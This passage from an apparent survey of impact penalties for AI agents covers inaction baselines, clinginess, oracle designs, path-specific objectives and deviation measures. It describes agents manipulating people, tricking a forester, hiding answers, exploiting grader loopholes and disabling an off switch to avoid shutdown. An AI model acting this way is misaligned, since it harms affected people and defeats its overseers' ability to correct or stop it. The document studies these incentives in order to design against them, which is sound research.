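Another possibility is to compare the agent with something more sensible than inaction. In the comments under Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simple policy to represent what should normally happen, and comparing each of the agent's actions with what that policy would do. If the policy closes doors and leaves rescued vases alone, the agent is penalized both for leaving the door open and for putting the vase back. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a related idea that Kosoy proposed in 2021, in which the reference is an agent that always hands the decision to a person. Kosoy uses this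 reference to judge performance, not impact, but a person would presumably get both cases right. The difficulty is that someone has to specify what should happen. Replying to a similar suggestion, Krakovna said that this usually takes human input for each environment, which impact penalties are generally meant to avoid.

For office software, designers already supply much of that input. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) studied the programs that grade language-model agents on such work. A task's postcondition requires the requested change, and its frame condition restricts all other changes. A grader that checked both once, at the end, would handle the vase and the door correctly. The agent would get no credit unless the requested change was still in place, it would lose credit for any other change it hadn't reversed, and it would have no ongoing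 reward to protect from shutdown. This only works if the task has an end and the designer can specify the requested change, and the grader would miss any harm that came later.

Existing graders are much better at checking that an agent did the requested work than at checking that it changed nothing else. Abrich tested graders by editing correct runs to introduce mistakes. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. But it passed 6 of the 15 runs in which repeating the last action changed the stored data again, including some that sent a coworker the same payment request twice. WorkArena, which uses business software in a browser, passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had mentioned, when it checked them once after submission. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so these figures don't measure how often agents make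 such mistakes. Three published training methods would give full reward to the run with the duplicate payment request, so an agent trained with them would have no incentive to withdraw the duplicate.

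## People's responses counted as the agent's impact

People react to what an agent does, for example by walking along a path it has cleared, copying its work or telling the neighbours about it. An inaction baseline cancels out whatever people would have done anyway, such as eating the sushi, but it doesn't cancel out these reactions, because the agent does nothing in the baseline and people have nothing to react to. A designer therefore has to decide whether the penalty should count the reactions, and either choice creates bad incentives.

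### A list of permitted changes

Alex Turner ran into this problem in 2018 while working on whitelisting, an early penalty. The designer lists acceptable changes, and the agent receives a penalty for any others. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability that each one is a particular kind of thing. Suppose it first gives an object a 90% chance of being a vase and a 10% chance of being a heap of shards, and later the reverse. Then 80 percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards", and the agent receives a proportional penalty unless that change is on the list. Each entry allows a change in one direction only, so an agent that may mend vases still gets a penalty for breaking them, unless that is listed too. The agent can learn the list from recordings of acceptable changes. Lindner and colleagues describe a related method in which the agent asks a person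 which features of the world it may change.

Turner tested whitelisting in 100 random gridworlds of up to five by five cells, with noise in the agent's view of the objects. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects on its way to the goal squares. The whitelisting agent broke almost none, although it failed to finish about ten of the worlds at the highest noise level.

Those worlds didn't test what happens when other people are around. The penalty depends on how an object changes, not on who changes it. If a person drops a plate, the agent is penalized as if it had dropped the plate itself, so it has an incentive to keep people away from plates. Turner called this clinginess, and noted that the agent might find it easiest to put everything breakable into some kind of protective stasis and work around it. The AI researcher Abram Demski thought this was the proposal's most damaging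 fault. A safeguard shouldn't worsen an AI that already does what people want, but whitelisting would make such an AI try to reduce everybody's impact.

Krakovna suggested adding an inaction baseline. Turner replied that the AI would still be penalized for people's reactions to its actions, and gave the example of sick people who will die unless an AI cures them. The designer can put "sick to healthy" on the list, but over the years the cured people will break things that nobody would have broken if they had died. The AI is penalized for each of them, so its best plan may be to cure the patients and then put them in stasis.

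The authorization rule in *Task Success Is Not Enough* is newer than the whitelist but similar to it. Agents made unauthorized changes most often when the instructions were ambiguous, but the rate still averaged 8.4% in unambiguous tasks with traps built into their structure. The benchmark score depends only on the agent's own run, so it gives the agent no reason to restrain a colleague who later uses the result. The benchmark also doesn't test what an agent would do if it could get the colleague to make the unauthorized change.

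### Turner's three cases

Turner then tried to work out which effects an agent should be penalized for. He imagined a person and a machine that each choose actions, where the machine has perfect knowledge of the person and of every action's consequences. Let H be the person's plan, M the machine's plan and ∅ doing nothing. E(H, M) is the set of all effects, immediate and delayed, of carrying out those plans. A minus sign between two sets removes from the first everything that is also in the second.

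In the simplest case, each makes one choice. One of the machine's buttons razes a city in return for a tiny gain. The machine should pay for

E(H, M) − E(H, ∅)

This is the inaction baseline, and it gives the right answer here. The person has no later turn, so she can't react to what the machine does.

Next, both make repeated choices in a fixed world, where no action affects which actions are available later or what those actions do. The person can now watch the machine and change her mind. Suppose she sees it press a button and responds by pressing one of her own, which floods a cellar. She wouldn't have done so if the machine had stayed idle, so the first formula makes the machine pay for the flood. Turner's comparison world therefore keeps her reaction and removes only the machine's actions:

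E(H, M) − E(H given M, ∅)

Here "H given M" is what she would do if she had seen the machine carry out M. She floods the cellar in both worlds, so the flood cancels out.

The last case involves repeated choices in a changing world. The machine pushes a vase to the left, and the person decides to break it. In the comparison world she makes the same movement, but the vase isn't there because the machine never pushed it. No vase breaks in that world, so the machine is again penalized for her decision.

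Turner's answer was to compare one step at a time. Let M:t be the machine's plan for the first t steps followed by doing nothing, and let H:t be the person's plan cut off in the same way. For each step t, a program works out

E(H:t, M:t) − E(H:t, M:t−1)

The two simulations differ only in the machine's action at step t, and both run long enough to show delayed effects. At step 1 the machine pushes the vase, so the simulations differ in where the vase is. At step 2 the person hits the vase in both simulations, because both include the push, so the breakage adds nothing to the penalty. Her plan also has to stop at step t. Otherwise, she would go on to hit the vase in the step-1 simulation with the push but not in the one without it, and the machine would be penalized for the breakage.

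Pooling these differences over all steps can penalize the machine for effects that never happen. If it pushes a vase off a table and then catches it, the vase still breaks in the simulation that stops after the push. Turner therefore kept only effects that also occur, at the same time step, when both sides carry out their full plans. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps but not with the number of people.

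This formula correctly handles two earlier examples, whereas each standard baseline gets at least one of them wrong. An agent that leaves the front door open is penalized when the wind breaks the vase, and it can avoid the penalty by closing the door in time. An agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt has no reason to put it back, since it would be penalized for the breakage. But the formula needs perfect forecasts, a world that divides neatly into events, and a rule for what counts as another agent. Krakovna suggested extending the exemption from people to anything in the environment that can react. If that includes the wind, the agent is no longer penalized for the broken vase and has no reason to close the door.

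### Holding people still or using them

Turner concluded that the formula removes clinginess but gives the machine another way to avoid the penalty. If the machine isn't penalized for what a person does, it can get her to do the damage through threats or more direct coercion. He came to see this as a possibly fundamental trade-off. A machine penalized for people's responses gains by taking away their freedom to respond, but a penalty that ignores those responses works only if people can't be manipulated.

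Here is an invented example of the two incentives, with a penalty weight β of 1. A robot earns 10 points for clearing a path into a wood that nobody visits. Clearing the path counts as 1 unit of impact, and the picnics and campfires of the people who then visit add 6. The robot can padlock the gate to keep everybody out, which counts as 1. It can also take a straighter route and earn 12 points for finishing sooner, but that route requires felling five trees, which counts as 5. The robot can fell them itself or trick a forester into doing it.

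| Plan | Robot pays for people's responses | Robot doesn't pay for them |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the path | 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Clear the path and padlock the gate | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Take the straight route and fell the trees | 12 − 6 − 6 = 0 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| Take the straight route and trick the forester | 12 − 1 − 11 = 0 | 12 − 1 = 11 |

Simply clearing the path is never the robot's best plan. It does better by padlocking the gate if the penalty counts people's responses as its impact, and by tricking the forester if the penalty doesn't.

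A compromise would be to count people's responses at a reduced weight. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, takes a similar middle position. It treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that comes about through a third party's free actions, and compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. But this guidance is meant to inform a model's judgement, not to set a weight in a reward function. In the wood example, no weight works, because clearing the path beats padlocking the gate only if responses count for less than a sixth of their full weight, and beats tricking the forester only if they count for more than two fifths. With different figures in the example, a range of weights would work, but the designer would have to find it without knowing in advance what people will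 do.

Turner thought that a better formula might use something like the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result according to how much each participant adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. When the machine pushes a vase and the person breaks it, neither could have produced the breakage alone, so each is responsible for half. The Shapley value would give the same split if the machine forced her to break the vase at gunpoint, because the breakage still takes both of them, but almost everyone would judge the two cases differently. Turner doubted that anyone could separate manipulation from ordinary influence without making value judgements.

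One alternative is to judge how the agent influences people instead of what they do afterwards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the harm in the process of manipulation, which undermines a person's ability to form her own beliefs, from any harmful outcome. The researchers measure process harm by how often a model uses manipulative cues, both when they steer it towards manipulating someone and when they don't. A penalty on such cues would penalise the robot for tricking the forester but not for the picnics. But someone still has to make a value judgement about which cues are manipulative, instead of which outcomes are bad, and the agent may find manipulative methods that nobody listed.

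Another alternative is to count only what the agent could foresee. Turner asked at what point people can say they didn't start a forest fire, if they might have lit it, persuaded someone else to light it, provoked someone unintentionally, or set off a long chain of accidents that ended in a fire. He suspected that people's sense of what is outside their control comes from uncertainty about the results, in which case the distinction wouldn't apply to his all-knowing machine. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that tips a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day. They wouldn't call this high impact, because any small event could have tipped such an election, and like Naiff and Goel they would count only predictable effects. Under their approach, the election result wouldn't count as the AI's impact, but the forester's felling of the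 trees would still count as the robot's, because the robot expects it. The picnics would count too, so the robot would still have a reason to padlock the gate.

### How much freezing people should cost

Krakovna wasn't convinced that penalizing the agent for people's responses would lead it to put people in stasis, because stopping people from acting is itself a large effect. Suppose people already visit the wood and would make 20 changes there without the robot. Padlocking the gate prevents those changes too. If the penalty counts each missing change, the padlock plan scores 8 − 20 = −12, and just clearing the path becomes the best plan, with a score of 3.

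Whether this works depends on the deviation measure. Whitelisting can't detect stasis, because it counts only changes that happen. Turner also didn't see how to count "stopping people from having effects" without creating a strong incentive to offset. And an agent can suppress responses selectively. If the robot hides the entrance to its new path, the path is useless to everyone else, and people keep using the wood exactly as before. If hiding the entrance counts as 1 unit, the plan nets 8 again.

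Yang and colleagues point out that measures based on outcomes or reachable states can miss a bystander's loss of influence over what happens next, so they measure the bystander's empowerment directly. An assistant usually doesn't know what bystanders want, but it can still estimate how much difference their actions make.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) had already built concern for other people into the reward. Its agents earn their own reward plus a term for how well others can expect to do afterwards. Freezing people lowers that term because a frozen person can't achieve anything. In gridworlds, the agents' behaviour ranged from self-centred to selfless depending on how much weight they gave the term. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies the idea to a robot chef that has to leave a shared kitchen usable for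 the students who come after it. In that model the other people follow fixed policies, so it is a poor test of an agent that can change what people are inclined to do.

Krakovna also thought that penalizing the agent for people's responses might have a good effect, by discouraging it from influencing people more than it should. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) offers some evidence from language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. When the researchers penalized favours that harmed the absent team, the harm rate among risky favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of what an edit had broken seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. The penalty applied only to harm,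 and one that applied to every effect on other people would probably have discouraged helping more.

Krakovna's third reply was that the sharper conflict may be between preventing manipulation and preventing offsetting. With an inaction baseline, the agent gains nothing by manipulating people, but it has a reason to offset. If it deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, every later human action differs from the comparison world, where everyone is dead, so the agent can lower its penalty by undoing the rescue. A stepwise inaction baseline that doesn't look ahead removes that incentive, but it lets the agent prompt people to act without being penalized for what they do later. She wondered whether combining the two baselines could avoid both problems.

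### Avoiding reactions and suppressing them

If the stepwise baseline uses inaction rollouts and the simulation includes people, the penalty for an action includes their predicted reactions to it. Once the agent has acted, those reactions are also part of the comparison world, so stopping them doesn't reduce its penalty.

Krakovna therefore distinguished two kinds of clinginess. *Ex post* clinginess is an incentive to suppress reactions that the agent has already provoked, and the stepwise baseline removes it. *Ex ante* clinginess is an incentive to choose actions that will provoke fewer reactions, which she considered desirable on the whole because it also stops the agent from doing damage through other people or obscure chains of events.

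Turner agreed that a reasonable person would show some *ex ante* clinginess, but he worried about an agent that constrains people in advance as much as it can. This could happen in the example of the unvisited wood if the penalty uses a stepwise baseline with rollouts and counts all change.

- If the robot clears the path and leaves it open, it pays 1 for the clearing and 6 for the predicted visitors, and nets 3.
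- If it clears the path and then padlocks the gate, it pays the same 7, then 1 for the padlock and 6 for the visits that the padlock prevents. It nets −4.
- If it padlocks the gate first, it pays 1, because nobody was going to visit anyway. It then pays 1 for clearing a path that nobody can reach, and nets 8.

The baseline prevents the robot from locking people out after the event but rewards it for doing so beforehand. Turner thought his rule against actions that don't advance the agent's goal would be needed to stop this. That rule would apply to using the padlock, which doesn't help to clear the path, but not to clearing a path too narrow for people to use, because each cut brings the robot closer to its goal. Whether the narrow path is considerate or useless depends on why the owner wanted a path.

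### An agent that only answers questions

All the intended effects of an answer depend on the people who read it. An AI that is penalized for people's responses might find a cure for cancer and keep it secret, because doctors who knew about it would use it.

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that lowering the penalty weight may not fix this. People could report and discuss even the fact that the AI had produced something, and this could affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of AI. If every noticeable answer has a large impact, the AI either says nothing or has a large impact, and no penalty weight gives a safe result in between. They also suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is on. This is meant to prevent reactions to the AI's mere existence, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions.

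The simplest way to get useful work out of such an AI is to exempt one chosen effect, its message, from the penalty. The designer compares two worlds in which the same message goes out, one where the AI wrote it and one where a random generator happened to produce it. The message's effects on its readers then cancel, and the penalty covers only the AI's other effects. This confines the danger to the message but doesn't restrict what the message can contain.

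A more careful version exempts a result from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice takes its place if the AI is off. If the stock turns out to be the best of the thousand, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares only worlds in which they make that announcement. Without the AI, they would make it one time in a thousand, when the random choice happened to be the best stock. The AI isn't penalized for making its owners rich, but it is penalized if the rest of the world differs from how it would look after a lucky guess.

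In their asteroid example, engineers need an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI wouldn't supply them, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. So the engineers build two AIs, Alice and Bob, each with a small chance of never turning on. Alice's goal is to output the correct x-coordinate with low impact, but her objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody has the y-coordinate and the laser misses, so a correct x-coordinate changes very little and Alice supplies it. Bob supplies the y-coordinate for the same reason. If each is 99% likely to be on, there is about a 98% chance that both are on and the laser hits the asteroid.

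Alice can believe that Bob is almost certainly on, but she chooses her actions for the rare worlds in which he is off. In those worlds she is penalised in full for any other impact, such as escaping or hiding something dangerous in her answer. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can observe each other. Alice would then have to act as if Bob were off while watching him work, and her behaviour would probably become undefined.

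The arrangement also assumes that half an answer is useless. If the engineers could find the y-coordinate themselves, or had time to try a thousand values, Alice's half would be enough to save the Earth. She would then have a large impact even with Bob off, and her penalty would give her a reason to withhold her coordinate. The method therefore works only for questions where neither half of the answer is much use to the readers alone, and the designer has to judge this without knowing the answer.

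Splitting an answer can be dangerous too. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, whose designers limit it to a list of short answers they believe are safe. If two Oracles each supply half of a longer answer, they could collude to give halves that are harmless separately but harmful together. Alice and Bob have no motive to collude, since neither cares what happens when both are on, but their goals don't rule out a harmful combination.

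Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design removes the Oracle's incentive to influence its readers, without needing an impact penalty. In most cases the designers switch the Oracle off with no reward, and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, a system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it has no reason to provoke a response or prevent one.

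The drawback is that the Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people see a forecast, the company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The only published forecast that would come true for that company is 10.5, so an Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have an incentive to raise the company's profit by forecasting more.

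An asteroid's position at noon doesn't depend on whether anyone has read a forecast of it, so one Oracle of this kind could be enough to aim the laser. But when the system hides an answer, the designers must not ask a second Oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. The designers then have no coordinates, and the asteroid hits.

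## Removing the incentive to act through people

Penalizing an agent for people's reactions gives it a reason to prevent them from reacting, but leaving those reactions out of the penalty gives it a reason to act through people. A designer can instead change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by influencing people. Researchers who take this approach start with a causal graph, which shows what affects what.

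### A recommender as a graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that usually shows the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. An arrow into a decision shows something the agent can observe before deciding, and all other arrows show direct effects.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect the clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. The graph therefore has two paths from the decision to the reward:

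- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The user's original opinions affect the influenced ones, but no arrow runs from the posts to the original opinions, because the system can't change the past.

Suppose the system chooses one feed for a month, either mixed or partisan. The mixed feed leaves a moderate user moderate, while the partisan feed soon makes the user extreme. These are invented figures for clicks per 100 posts:

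| Feed | Moderate user | Extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50 | 30 |
| Partisan | 40 | 90 |

A moderate user prefers the mixed feed. But the system earns 90 clicks with the partisan feed and only 50 with the mixed one, because the partisan feed changes the user.

### Influence as a means and as a side effect

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is part of how the agent earns its reward. Let W be the variable, U the total reward and d some alternative decision. Let W_d be the value that W would have had under d, and U(W_d) the reward if the agent keeps its own decision but W takes that value. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a d for which

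E[ U(W_d) ] ≠ E[ U ]

where E is the expected value, given what the agent observes. In the example, the best decision is the partisan feed, which earns 90. If the system showed the partisan feed but the user had the opinions that the mixed feed would have produced, it would earn 40. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains the definition using two imaginary copies of the decision. The first copy affects the world only through the variable, and the second affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the reward.

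*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) originally called this a control incentive. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the longer name to distinguish the incentive from control that is only a side effect. Both papers use the same graphical test, which requires a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The incentive can't exist without such a path, but the path doesn't guarantee that it exists or show how strong it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent also needs such a path to cause an outcome intentionally.

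Carey's thesis adds a broader idea, the impact incentive, which also covers side effects. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than some threshold away from where a chosen baseline policy would have left it. For example, suppose the partisan feed also makes the user quarrel with relatives. The quarrels don't affect clicks, but the system's best policy still causes them. The test for an impact incentive is whether arrows lead from the decision to both the variable and the reward. The variable doesn't have to affect the reward.

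| Variable | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Influenced opinions | Possible | Possible |
| Quarrels with relatives | Ruled out | Possible |

An impact penalty on the user's opinions would add an arrow from the opinions to the reward. Carey points out that the penalty therefore creates an instrumental control incentive, because the agent will try to keep the opinions close to their baseline.

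The same test explains the robot's behavior in the wood. The robot padlocks the gate because a path to its penalty runs through the visitors, and it tricks the forester because a path to the finished route runs through the forester.

### Computing the reward with one path cut

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting the unwanted path out of the calculation. For the recommender, the designer's program would do the following:

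1. It takes a default action that the designer has chosen, such as showing the mixed feed.
2. It works out what the user's opinions would be after that action.
3. For each available feed, it predicts the clicks as if the user had those opinions.
4. It shows the real user the feed with the most predicted clicks.

If a is the action under consideration, ā the default action and Z(ā) the value that the protected variable Z would have after the default, the objective is

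score(a) = U( a, Z(ā) )

With the mixed feed as the default, the program assumes a moderate user throughout.

| Feed | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50 | 50 |
| Partisan | 90 | 40 |

The system now shows the mixed feed. It still has an incentive to find posts the user likes, because the direct path from posts to clicks remains.

Like an impact penalty, this method needs a baseline, but it puts the baseline value of one variable directly into the reward calculation. The designer therefore doesn't need a deviation measure or a penalty weight for that variable.

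Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get the baseline value. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or keep the variable at its present value. In each case, the value must not depend on the action under consideration, since such dependence would restore the path.

They illustrate the third method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short route. With the path-specific objective, the score is calculated as if the person stayed in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route.

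The same method works for the robot in the wood if the designer protects people's behaviour and makes doing nothing the default. By default, nobody visits the wood and the forester leaves the trees standing. With the earlier figures, the plans score:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear the path | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Clear the path and padlock the gate | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Take the straight route and fell the trees | 12 − 6 = 6 |
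| Take the straight route and trick the forester | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The padlock prevents no visits in this calculation, so it only adds to the penalty. Tricking the forester doesn't work either, because the trees stay standing there and the robot never finishes the route. Simply clearing the path is now the best plan, which it wasn't at any weight on people's responses.

### Influence that nobody intended

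Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for parts of the world that are both subtle and manipulable. A part is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for. Users' political opinions are an example, since few people would want a company to decide what those should be. A part is manipulable if an agent can easily harm it by influencing it deliberately.

The method is safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

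Without stability, a system with no instrumental control incentive over a user's opinions can still change them just as much as a system that has one. In the recommender example, suppose a moderate user clicks on 60 partisan posts out of 100 instead of 40. The path-specific objective then gives the partisan feed 60 and the mixed feed 50, so the system shows the partisan feed and the user becomes extreme.

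Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who got good recommendations came back more often, and all users grew more interested in the topics the system showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, and drifted faster when they were accurate, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics.

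Nobody can prove that opinions are stable in general, but one counterexample can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences might be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. Preferences seem less likely to be stable under the influence of a recommender, which can push the same person in the same direction every day. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) describe how recommendations shape users' opinions, which can then influence later recommendations.

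Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, illustrate a related problem with a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy items. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may conclude that the sword is worth the price, although a plain longsword works equally well. Suppose the designer protects the player's opinion of the two swords, so that the game predicts purchases as if the player still knew they were equally good. If both kinds of opponent teach the player that swords are useful, the game predicts that the player will buy the cheap one in either case. The game then has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword, but it has no incentive to avoid that opponent either, so it might still make that choice.

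The system may even prefer that opponent for another reason. If people with flashy swords happen to be better at showing new players how useful swords are, the system will choose them to teach this, and the player will also come away overrating the flashy sword. Armstrong warned in the comments that when a protected variable and the reward are statistically linked, an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The researchers who proposed the incentive test agreed that an agent can still influence the variable without having an incentive to do so.

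### What the designer has to know

The designer needs a graph that includes every important path through the person. If the graph includes the user's opinions but not their mood, the recommender may still earn more clicks by making people angry. The designer also can't protect everything about the person, because clicking is something the person does, and if the program fixed clicks at their default value, every feed would score the same. Similarly, an AI rewarded for curing patients would gain nothing by publishing a cure if the calculation held doctors' decisions fixed. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

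The default matters just as much. If the designer makes the partisan feed the default because most users already get it, the program scores the feeds as if the user were extreme. The partisan feed gets 90 and the mixed feed gets 30, so the program shows the partisan feed.

The program also has to predict how a user with one set of opinions would respond to a feed that would have changed those opinions, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't measure this without further assumptions, except for effects over a single time step. Carey and colleagues suggested training the prediction model on data from users who had each seen only one post. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objects that this would leave much less data to learn from. Carey reports that, under some assumptions, a program can infer the missing clicks from gradual shifts in users' behaviour.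 An impact penalty can avoid this problem by comparing the spread of opinions under two policies, which an experimenter could measure by giving different feeds to different groups.

The result of the graphical test depends on what the designer counts as the agent. Carey's example is Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the future reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole program, a path runs from its action through the future state of the world to the reward, so it may have an instrumental control incentive over that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its goal is the estimate, and no path runs through the future state. The machine is the same in both cases, and its influence on the future can be just as finely tuned to the reward. A graph with no forbidden path is therefore weak evidence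 of safety unless the designer has a good reason for drawing the agent's boundary there.

### No motive for care

Even with the right graph and default, a path-specific objective only removes the incentive to act through people. The robot in the wood has no reason to lock visitors out or trick the forester, but it also has no reason to keep its path away from dry grass where visitors' campfires could spread, because its objective is calculated as if the visitors never come.

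If the person in the ice cream example ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route, because the calculation now starts with the person in the water. Farquhar and colleagues see this as useful flexibility, since the agent adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause. But the objective gives it no reason to pull the person out.

Carey finds a similar gap in a proposal for AI systems that people can shut down. The system chooses its actions as if it couldn't influence whether someone gives the shutdown instruction, so it has a reason to prepare for the instruction but no incentive to prevent it. However, it also has no incentive to give people the information they need to decide whether to shut it down.

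Carey therefore recommends a path-specific objective when the designer is worried that the recommender will manipulate users but doesn't mind their opinions changing in other ways. Carey considers an impact penalty more appropriate when political campaigners are using the site to radicalize people and the designer wants the recommender to resist them. But that penalty makes the reward depend on users' opinions again, which gives the recommender a reason to control those opinions.

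## Bad incentives from how change is counted

Even with a good baseline, a deviation measure can miss some harms or score a harmless change the same as a disaster.

### The second vase

Krakovna and colleagues describe a room with two vases and an agent whose only task is to do nothing. The agent can break either vase, and nobody can mend a broken one. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With an inaction baseline, the comparison state always has both vases whole, so the agent could reach all four states from it.

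| What the agent has broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| One vase | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both vases | 1 | 3/4 |

Unreachability depends only on the route back to the baseline. If an agent breaks one of two vases, that route is already closed, so breaking the second adds no penalty, even though it raises the number of states the agent can't get back to from two to three, out of four. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this a "what the hell effect". It matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. Once a cooking robot has broken the eggs for an omelette, unreachability adds no penalty for breaking the plates as well.

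Relative reachability also levels off, but more slowly. In a room with any number of vases, breaking j of them makes a share 1 − 2^(−j) of the states unreachable. The first broken vase adds 1/2 to the deviation, the second adds 1/4 and the tenth adds less than 0.001, so a robot that has already broken many vases has little reason to avoid breaking more. Attainable utility can avoid this problem if the designer picks suitable goals. For example, if there are m vases and a separate goal for keeping each one whole, every break adds 1/m.

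Unreachability has a further problem in large worlds, where an agent can rarely restore the exact baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for getting close. If the nearest state the agent can reach is a distance δ from the target, the credit is e^(−δ). If the distance is the number of vases in a different condition, unreachability is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63 after one break and 1 − e^(−2) = 0.86 after two. Breaking the second vase therefore adds to the penalty again, but the designer now has to specify which states are similar.

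Switching to a stepwise inaction baseline helps in the two-vase room. After the first break, the comparison world also has a broken vase, so breaking the second incurs a new penalty of 1. But the measure still ignores the size of each change. An agent that breaks a hundred vases with one sweep of its arm gets the same penalty as one that breaks a single vase.

### The box in the corner

The box world tests for this. The short route leaves the box stuck in a corner and the detour leaves it movable, but neither push is completely reversible. If the agent pushes the box back after the detour, it ends up on the wrong side of the box, so the agent and the box can't both return to their starting positions. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum on either route, and the agent takes the shorter one.

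*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarizing the 2019 experiments on relative reachability and attainable utility, reports that unreachability led the agent to push the box into the corner with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led it to take the detour, pushing the box right instead. These two measures penalize the corner push more because a box in the corner rules out every state with the box somewhere else, while a box on the right rules out far fewer states.

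In Krakovna and colleagues' first experiments, in 2018, relative reachability produced the detour for penalty weights β from 0.05 to 2. That version summed the losses over all states instead of averaging them, so the range doesn't apply to the averaged formula. Neither unreachability nor a simple distance measure produced the detour at any weight. Unlike unreachability, the distance measure failed because it gave the same penalty for moving the box one square down as for moving it one square right, although the agent can move the box again from only one of those positions.

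The post compares the deviation measure to a filter on the baseline's properties because it can hide an incentive that the baseline causes, as with the rescued vase. But the baseline can't correct a flaw in the measure. If the measure gives two pushes the same number, no choice of baseline will make the agent prefer the safer one.

### A switch that costs nothing to disable

Relative reachability ignores gains so that an agent isn't penalized for making more things possible. As a result, it also doesn't penalize an agent for disabling its off switch. In the comparison world, the agent does nothing, is switched off and loses all its abilities. Disabling the switch lets it keep them, which counts as a gain. The penalty is therefore max(0 − V, 0) = 0, where V is what the agent can still achieve. Raising the penalty's weight β doesn't help, because β multiplies a penalty of zero.

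The agent will often have a reason to use this gap. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. A continuing reward for finished work gives the agent more reason to avoid deactivation. The gap also covers other gains in ability, such as acquiring money or passwords the agent would not have had by default.

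Turner and colleagues therefore count all change in ability, and they built a gridworld called Correction to test the choice. The agent goes off after two time steps unless it disables a switch, and an indicator turns yellow one step beforehand. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, but the agent can't get there without disabling the switch, which takes 2 points off the hidden score. The best it can do is accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished, for a hidden score of 0. These are the results from 2019:

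| Penalty | Baseline | Changes counted | Looks ahead with rollouts | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | No | Disabled |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Yes | Disabled |
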